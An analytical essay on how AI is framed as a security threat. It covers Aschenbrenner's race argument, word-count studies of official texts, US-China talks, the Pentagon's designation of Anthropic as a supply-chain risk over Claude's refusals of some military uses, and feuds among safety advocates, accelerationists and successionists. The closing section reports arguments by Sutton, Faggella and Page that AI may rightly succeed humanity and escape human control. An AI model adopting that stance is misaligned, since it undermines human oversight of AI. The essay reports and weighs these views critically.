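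Aschenbrenner's argument has all the usual parts of a securitizing move. The referent object is the free world, with the United States as its defender, and the threat is that China or another adversary builds superintelligence first. His main audience is the American national security establishment. He wants it to take extraordinary measures, above all "the Project", a government-led effort to build superintelligence under military-grade security.

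At least some of this audience seems to have been receptive. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner may not have persuaded its members, who had worried about China long before he wrote.

Futerman replied within weeks. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity", and found that only one of the seven uses of "existential" unambiguously meant the danger of AGI to everyone. These counts are suggestive, but they probably make Aschenbrenner look less concerned about shared dangers than he is, because a writer can discuss such dangers at length without using the word "humanity". The forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports that he also called aligning superhuman AI a difficult problem that deserved a great deal of money and effort.

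Futerman's main objection is that describing AI development as a race helps to create one. States rely on military strength and secrecy to defend the nation, but a danger to everyone calls for mutual restraint. Once officials believe that national survival depends on being first, a moratorium or a joint international project starts to look like defeat. They may also keep racing when they have no competitor, as the Manhattan Project did after the German bomb project had failed.

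Aschenbrenner answers part of this by arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of its lead to work on safety. Futerman doubts that it would, because officials who had built the lead by convincing everyone that survival depended on supremacy would then have to persuade the same people to relax. That seems difficult but not impossible, since Western governments managed détente after two decades of treating the Soviet Union as a mortal enemy.

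Futerman also points to the danger of war. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. If China's leaders agreed, they would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the Project succeeded. The same fear might lead both sides to negotiate, since neither can be sure of winning and neither has yet built the superintelligence it would be giving up. In the 1940s, by contrast, the United States already had the bomb, and Soviet leaders did not want to give up building their own until the Americans had surrendered theirs.

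Futerman suggested that AGI might be too expensive to build without a heavily securitized state project, in which case refusing to securitize it would delay its development. Private companies have since paid for enormous data centres without such a project, which weakens this argument.

### The case for taking the danger seriously

Aschenbrenner made a securitizing move, but he may still be right. His defenders can say that a Chinese lead would be dangerous because, as the *Summary of Situational Awareness* puts the argument, it might enable a stable totalitarian regime covering the whole world. Dictators have so far died or faced rebellions, but a ruler with loyal AI soldiers and officials might have to worry much less about rebellion, and values locked in this way could last. Such an outcome could meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe without killing anyone.

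The Chinese government has detained Uyghurs for wearing veils or using certain phone apps. That record is better evidence of what it will do with surveillance technology than a difference in values is.

However, much of that repression keeps the Communist Party in power, and a party that no longer feared losing power might feel less need for repression. Some Chinese leaders presumably also want people to flourish. We should not rely on this too much, because the population would have no way to correct rulers who wanted something else.

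A more serious problem is that the argument applies to any small group with unchecked control of superintelligence, not just one in China. The few officials running a secret American project could become such a group. American courts, elections and newspapers make that less likely, but the Project's secrecy would weaken some of those checks. The danger of authoritarian lock-in is therefore a reason to want power over the most capable AI shared among many people, and only sometimes a reason to want one country to win.

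### Measuring the language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 American "speech acts" from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" or "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They then sorted the texts by whether each one presented AI as a threat, with an enemy and an urgent need to act, or as a risk to manage through precaution and rules. Two texts treated AI as an ordinary political issue instead.

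| Share of all codings in the document | Biden's executive order (2023) | National Security Commission on AI (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

The commission's report contained 696 references to China. Humanity was more often the referent object in the technical texts. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction as threat-based macrosecuritization, whereas statements from international meetings of scientists treat AI as a risk. They place Aschenbrenner with the national securitizers, even though he writes about the free world.

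They are less pessimistic than Futerman about national framing. A government that fears biological weapons might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make everyone safer. A government that fears Chinese spies might make companies guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this would also keep the weights from terrorists. They think it matters most whether officials see AI itself or a foreign rival as the main danger.

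The study uses Sears's theory and received comments from Futerman, so it does not independently confirm either's work. A commission on national security will write about armies whatever it believes about existential threats, so some of the differences between the documents may reflect their subjects. The method can't show whether the documents persuaded any audience. The study also does not report how often any code for democracy, freedom or values appeared, so it provides more evidence about threats and rules than about a contest between value systems.

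Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023–2025. Their software moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which words appeared in it together. They scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

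| Texts | Closest word to "safety" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.517 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.383 |
| China (*anquan*) | Stability | 0.242 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things. European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to make reliable, and Chinese officials as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. In their view, international coordination fails because the governments have no shared object to coordinate on.

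The word counts support the European result much better than the American or Chinese results. In the American texts, "safety" appeared in 280 windows, "robustness" in 15, and both in 14. The published scores imply about 2,010 windows in total, so chance would predict roughly 2 shared windows, and 14 gives the reported score of 0.383. But if the window moves one word at a time, a single word falls into 15 windows, so the whole American result for "robustness" seems to rest on one mention. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, which could come from as few as nine mentions, while "health" appears in 975 European windows.

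Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal and not necessarily what officials do. Their example of an American text is the Biden executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. None of the 20 words they list as closest to *anquan* refers to ideology or to a foreign rival. Chinese officials may still worry about either, but these texts on AI governance are a poor place to look for evidence of it.

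### What governments have done

American officials have often described AI as a contest of values. The National Security Commission on AI did so in its 2021 final report. The Trump administration put more weight on winning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the president called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

China's government treats ideology as a security matter mainly at home. Its 2015 National Security Law lists keeping the leading role in the ideological sphere among the state's security tasks, and the government applies the same idea when it screens AI models for socialist core values. Jinghan Zeng, in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), argues that the central government has presented AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local officials, companies and researchers.

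The table separates the reasons behind several measures. The sorting is a judgement, since governments rarely have just one reason.

| Measure | Military, commercial or safety reason | Claim about values |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on advanced chips for China, October 2022 | Chips help China build weapons and plan military operations | Chips also help it commit human rights abuses |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Economic and military dominance | Officials should test Chinese models for censorship and party talking points |
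| US permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, December 2025 | Jobs and revenue, with the government taking 25 percent of sales | None of importance |
| China's rules for generative AI, 2023 | Orderly growth of the industry | Output must uphold socialist core values |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Accidents and misuse | None of importance |

Of these measures, only China's content rules rest mainly on a claim about values, and they apply to services offered to people in China. The United States cites human rights in its chip controls, but the controls would make sense on military grounds alone. The H200 decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that a Chinese lead would end free societies, because governments don't normally allow sales of useful equipment to an enemy that threatens their existence in return for a share of the revenue. But officials who believe in such a threat may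 have lost the argument inside the administration.

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. This fits Sears's account better than Guo and Zhang's, because the mismatch seems to have come more from the Chinese delegation's different priorities than from confusion about what "AI safety" meant. The two countries still managed some cooperation that November, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

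Formal engagement then stalled until Trump visited China in May 2026. The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said that the two countries should make AI serve "the progress of human civilization". South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) gives a more concrete motive. Both governments worry that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse AI, a concern they can share even though they disagree about democracy.

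After Xi met Trump in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The two governments agreed to talk while the United States kept many of its chip controls, so treating AI as a national security matter has not ruled out cooperation, at least on narrow questions.

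### From winning the race to keeping the prize

If officials believe a Chinese victory in the AI race would end free societies for good, every advanced chip sold to China seems to bring that catastrophe closer, and refusing to sell looks like self-defence. They could apply the same reasoning after winning the race. China, or anyone who shared its government's values, might use any gains it received from superintelligence to try again, so sharing those gains would look like surrender.

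The second step is much weaker than the first. Extra chips might change who wins while the race is undecided, but a winner with the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner expects would have little to fear from a rival with a small share. The more complete the victory, the harder it is to justify withholding everything on security grounds. The winner could still object that the loser's government would use its share to repress its own citizens, but that is a reason to protect those citizens and get resources to them, not to leave them with nothing. The billion people in China also hold many different values, and few of them chose their government.

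None of the writers discussed here openly argues that China or people with authoritarian values should receive no share of the post-AI future. The Carnegie Endowment comes close to part of that argument, but it is discussing policy during the race. It rejects easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and says that a grand bargain leading to a broad détente in AI competition would be "neither realistic nor desirable".

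Aschenbrenner proposes that, once it is clear the United States will win, it offer China a deal in which China accepts limits on superintelligence in return for peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a similar but more demanding deal. A coalition of democracies would secure military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Its adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same deal.

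Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, a rival value system could survive and its holders could have some resources. Under Amodei's, their share might depend on how far they gave up promoting their values. In either case, the winner would decide whether the loser had kept the bargain, and the loser would have little power to hold the winner to it.

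## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In 2026, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, designated the American AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. American officials usually apply the language of national security to foreign rivals, and Anthropic seems to be the first American company to receive this label. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented.

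### From a contract to a threat

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

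In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A Pentagon spokesman, in a statement covered by Fox News, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about who would decide how Claude could be used than about any planned use.

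A military operation then added to the distrust. Media reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation during a conversation with a software vendor. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

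On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was putting American lives at risk, and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth wrote that the company's stance was "fundamentally incompatible with American principles". He ordered the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

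Michael completed a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, three days after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had acted under two laws that use similar terms for supply-chain risk but define it differently. Challenges under one of them must go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

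| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless the matter is urgent |
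| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts by hostile parties, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found little support for the department's fears. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not contradict, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government then pointed instead to the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin saw no specific reason to think Anthropic was more likely to do this than other software suppliers.

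In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates its product by openly training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble, but he thought the statute depended on what a supplier does and not on its reasons, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. Claude's refusals had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the appeals court counted such refusals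 even though Anthropic had resolved them.

The different wording explains why the courts could reject one designation and uphold the other, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it should have heard from the company before acting. Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation, and that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough.

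This second disagreement arises partly because the courts were reviewing different measures. Lin reviewed Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business between private companies, which make retaliation easier to infer. The appeals court reviewed a narrower exclusion from the department's own supply chain. But the same officials had announced all of these measures within about an hour, for the same stated reasons.

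### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

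Her reading seems better because the law lists sabotage and malicious functions immediately before "otherwise manipulate", and readers normally take the last item in such a list to resemble the others. But Congress wrote "any person" in this statute after writing "an adversary" in the earlier one, and the majority could reasonably ask why Congress changed the wording.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objects in its petition that the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which almost every software company does to its own products. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny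 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. This is a small sample, and it leaves out the petitions that the court turned down. Meanwhile, the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force.

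### When one official's judgement is enough

Under section 4713, the head of an agency must determine in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Nobody outside the agency has to agree beforehand. If the agency head also finds the matter urgent, the supplier learns of the decision only after it takes effect. A court can review the decision later, so in practice the acceptance that matters comes from judges and depends on how much they defer to the agency.

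The appeals court deferred heavily to the Pentagon. In April, while the United States was fighting Iran, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. In September a majority of the same panel held that the department had "reasonably feared" what Anthropic might do, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). According to Anthropic's petition, the majority also called the department's procedural shortcuts harmless because hearing the company first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This reasoning is troubling because an official who had firmly made up his mind would owe a supplier less of a hearing than one open to persuasion.

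There are good arguments for deference. Judges know less than officers about what a weapons system needs and can't always see secret evidence. If judges are wrong about a supplier, soldiers may die. Katsas worried that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

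These arguments are weaker when the evidence is public and the official has an interest in the outcome. The government filed its whole administrative record openly in California, so Lin could see how thin it was. The department's rules for section 3252 called for a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Lin cited a 2010 Supreme Court decision for the principle that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", although that decision upheld the government's restrictions on speech. She also reported that the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

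Hegseth excluded Anthropic before any court reviewed the decision, and two of three judges later found his fear reasonable. In Germany, by contrast, a government has to convince the Constitutional Court before a party can be banned.

### The order against "woke AI"

The administration had already made rules about values in the AI models it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that described "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as "an existential threat to reliable AI". This wording is unusually close to the Copenhagen School's definition of a securitizing move, with reliable AI as the referent object and a set of values as the threat. As an example, the order mentioned a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them.

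The measures are much milder than the language. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Models should answer factual questions truthfully, and developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put the principles into contracts and to obtain documents such as a model's usage policy and a description of how it works. A supplier that breaks the rules gets time to fix the problem before losing the contract, though it may then have to pay for removing its model.

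A government can reasonably want accurate answers, and a model that depicts Vikings as black to suit its developer's preferences does not provide them. The neutrality principle is harder to apply fairly, because the order names DEI as its example of ideological dogma, so officials may look harder for that than for the opposite bias. Matched requests, of the kind that could reveal bias in a content filter, would help here too. An agency could ask a model for the best case for and against affirmative action and check whether it argues one side less well.

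In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth brought the two disputes together by requiring "any lawful use" in the department's AI contracts and telling the department not to use models whose ideological "tuning" interfered with truthful answers. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that includes values such as privacy and political freedom. After the appeals court's ruling, officials could argue that some of this training is manipulation under section 4713. But every developer trains its models to prefer some answers to others. If nearly all training counts as manipulation, the definition excludes almost no developer, and the outcome depends on which training the official considers dangerous.

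The statute also requires that the manipulation interfere with how the product works and that the exclusion be necessary. These limits would protect suppliers better if courts closely examined an official's findings on them.

### Whether securitization describes the case

The posts of 27 February contain most parts of a securitizing move. The actors, Trump and Hegseth, presented an ideologically driven company as a threat to soldiers' lives, national security and the president's command of the military, and they demanded immediate action. But neither man claimed that Anthropic could destroy the United States, so the threat they described was grave rather than clearly existential.

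Many of those who had to act did not need to be persuaded that Anthropic was dangerous in order to comply. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", citing the president's order, and several agencies cut off access within hours. This looks more like obedience than acceptance of a claim about danger. Contractors had a commercial reason to comply whether or not they believed the claim, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with the company.

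Some of the measures were plainly exceptional. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The exclusion under section 4713 is harder to classify. Floyd might count it as an ordinary measure if Katsas is right that Hegseth used an existing law as its text allows. If Henderson is right, Hegseth used a law against saboteurs to win a contract dispute, which would be harder to call ordinary.

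It is also doubtful that officials believed their own claim. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a risk. She also cited news reports that the National Security Agency began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, since a military can't replace software immediately. Securitization theory does not require speakers to be sincere, but bargaining explains much of this behaviour at least as well. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for other AI companies. In Vuori's terms, that would be closer to deterrence, which works if listeners are afraid, even if they disagree.

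It is hardest to judge whether Anthropic's values were the target. Neither court held that they were. Lin found retaliation for speech but declined to rule on the separate claim of viewpoint discrimination. OpenAI's own deal with the department, announced on the evening of 27 February, gives some support to Katsas's explanation. OpenAI said it too opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted use for all lawful purposes. This suggests that the department could accept a company with similar views if it signed.

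Michael's memo supports Lin's view. It listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen, and a company's tone in interviews has no bearing on whether its software works. The department had also accepted the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them dangerous. Lin also infers that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing, but this is less convincing, because Hegseth's ultimatum offered it that way out. The evidence fits a mixture of motives. Anthropic's refusal of the term started the dispute, and anger at public criticism probably made the response much harsher.

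Even a rule about contract terms can exclude people for their values. Anthropic said that dropping its limits would contradict "our deeply held values", so a term requiring it to do so worked somewhat like an oath that a believer cannot take. An army may still refuse to hire a sincere pacifist as a soldier. Telling every business in the country not to employ him would go further, and Hegseth's order to contractors came close to that.

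### A lost customer and a costly refusal

After the two rulings, Anthropic has lost its business with the department and its military work with the department's contractors, but it can sell to everyone else. It had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Lin blocked the broadest of them but accepted that the department may choose its own AI suppliers. Anthropic's employees and supporters keep their votes, their property and their freedom to argue. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a state would deny people who hold a particular value system any share of the post-AI future.

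Anthropic is also an unusual victim because it is one of the companies that control AI. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, and people who distrust Anthropic's politics have reason to worry about a private company deciding how a state may use AI. Michael supported the charge by saying that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officers called it in real time. Having to call a company during an operation does look somewhat like a veto, but the contract's two fixed limits do not, since the department was free to decline the contract.

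The ruling matters more for people who might refuse to help exclude others. If a government asked developers to help it identify and monitor people who hold a particular value system, a developer's refusal could be one of the few remaining obstacles. The appeals court has allowed officials to treat such a refusal as a national security risk, provided that the requested use is lawful and a court considers their fear reasonable. Other developers have seen the consequences of Anthropic's refusal. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's warning that any American business could face the same punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand.

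## How AI safety advocates, accelerationists and successionists cast one another as threats

The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over how the military could use an existing model. The argument over whether anyone should build far more capable AI is older and much harsher, and people on different sides have accused one another of bringing on mass death or tyranny. Most of these people don't control any AI, but some have a lot of money and political influence, and AI controllers have heard their accusations for years.

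### Safety advocates: everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made some of the safety camp's most drastic proposals. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), his reply in TIME magazine, called this far too little. He predicts that superhuman AI will kill everyone on Earth unless people first learn how to make it safe. He thinks this could easily take thirty years, and he argues that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to try again.

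Yudkowsky wants governments to stop all large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for militaries. They would track every advanced chip sold and cap the computing power anyone may use for training. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, other countries should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky wrote for policymakers and for people outside the AI industry. Friends had told him that people outside the industry tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then" when they first heard about the danger.

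Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that an airstrike on a data centre in America or China would start a war. The headline is fair only if it includes Yudkowsky's prediction that nobody would survive advanced AI. He would accept a nuclear war, which some people would survive, to prevent that outcome. A reader who expects the data centre to produce only a better chatbot will think he wants to risk millions of lives for no reason.

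Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They would put any group of more than eight of the best 2024 chips under international monitoring and ban the publication of research into more efficient AI methods. The ban would restrict speech, but only about technical results.

In both texts the threat is a machine, and the rules would apply to everyone. Accelerationists and Yudkowsky alike would lose the right to train very large models.

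### Accelerationists: delay would kill

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that societies "grow or die", and that stagnation leads to internal fighting, collapse and death. He expects AI to prevent deaths from many common causes, from car crashes to pandemics. He therefore argues that slowing AI down would cost lives, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

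The manifesto also contains what Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) calls a "literal enemies list", which includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "sustainability" and "trust and safety". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* quotes Andreessen's explanation that the enemies are "not bad people—but rather bad ideas", and he ends by inviting everyone to join him. But his talk of murder makes it hard to separate people from ideas, because murder normally implies that someone is responsible.

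Andreessen mostly wants governments to leave technology alone. This fits securitization theory awkwardly, because the theory describes actors who seek permission to break rules, while he wants to stop people from making them. 404 Media objects that he is attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology as such, and that leaving every decision to markets favours investors like him.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture more energy, and that people should help this process along. He thinks regulators rely on models far too simple for the society they are trying to steer, and that they suppress the variety a civilisation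 needs to adapt. He therefore calls trying to hold humanity in its present state a "recipe for catastrophic failure".

In his notes, Beff also declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which makes him a successionist as well as an accelerationist. Andreessen insists that machines work for people and that people will always be their masters, so critics who treat the two men as one camp wrongly accuse him of successionism.

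### Thiel's legionnaires

In the autumn of 2025, Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports from recordings that Thiel expects this century's Antichrist to be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the Antichrist's "legionnaires", on the grounds that they argue for a world government that would stop science.

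Thiel fears a single world state that takes power by promising to save people from catastrophe. He already sees parts of such a system in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions. But he declined to offer a "systematic formula" for resisting it and told his listeners to think for themselves. In the most worrying passage of Reason's account, he spoke approvingly of a Cold War anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". That is the usual argument for exceptional measures, although he was talking about communists and didn't propose such measures against AI researchers.

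His description of his opponents is partly right. Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis describes a situation that would call for much stronger global governance, and Yudkowsky wants a treaty that states would enforce with bombs. But neither man wants to stop all science, and Yudkowsky considered exempting AI that works only on biology.

Thiel returned to the theme in "The Pope and the Antichrist", an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things* in July 2026. The essay draws on Pope Benedict XVI. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) recounts that Benedict once opened a lecture in New York with a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a respected biblical scholar. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the essay's own Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks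 about safety and ethics, and uses fear of climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping powers.

According to the National Catholic Reporter, Thiel had also said two weeks earlier, at the Aspen Ideas Festival, that Pope Leo XIV was in effect working for the Chinese communists, because his encyclical on AI might slow down America but not China. The audience laughed, but Massimo Faggioli, a theologian at Villanova University, saw the remark as a sign of a wartime mentality in which anyone who isn't helping us is helping the enemy.

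### Successionists: humanity is not entitled to stay in charge

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview, *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), he gives a four-step argument:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
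2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's opponents mainly dispute his first step. Yudkowsky hopes governments can agree on a halt before it is too late, while Thiel fears they will agree on far too much. The fourth step is also less certain than Sutton suggests, because the most intelligent people rarely hold the most power. He could reply that humans differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap he expects between humans and AI.

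Even if all four steps are right, they don't show that succession would be good. Sutton said it could turn out well or badly, and that we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel accepted the argument but replied that we would also worry about handing power to human descendants if we expected them to be Nazis. Sutton answered that people should try to make the future good, but should avoid the "entitlement" of thinking they must always do well because they were here first.

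Sutton sees the danger as coming from people who try to control AI out of fear. In a 2025 speech reported in the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated*, he accused organisations that benefit from this fear of stoking it. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, he recommends "decentralized cooperation" for both people and machines. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* explains this as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit.

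The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor". In a WIRED article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he defines this as an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to let it, rather than people, decide how life develops. His podcast addresses leaders in technology, policy and AI research, and its episode with Sutton, *Richard Sutton* (Faggella), is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Not all successionists are accelerationists, however. Faggella told WIRED that his 2025 gathering in San Francisco was, if anything, an argument for slowing AI down, so that people don't build an unworthy successor by mistake.

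In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes the best-known quarrel over succession, which he witnessed at a party. Google co-founder Larry Page argued that digital life was a natural and desirable next step, and called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for treating some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk (2023) dates a similar argument to 2013, while The New York Times places one in 2015, so either the two men argued more than once or one of the dates is wrong. Musk has often retold the story, but Page has said very little about it in public.

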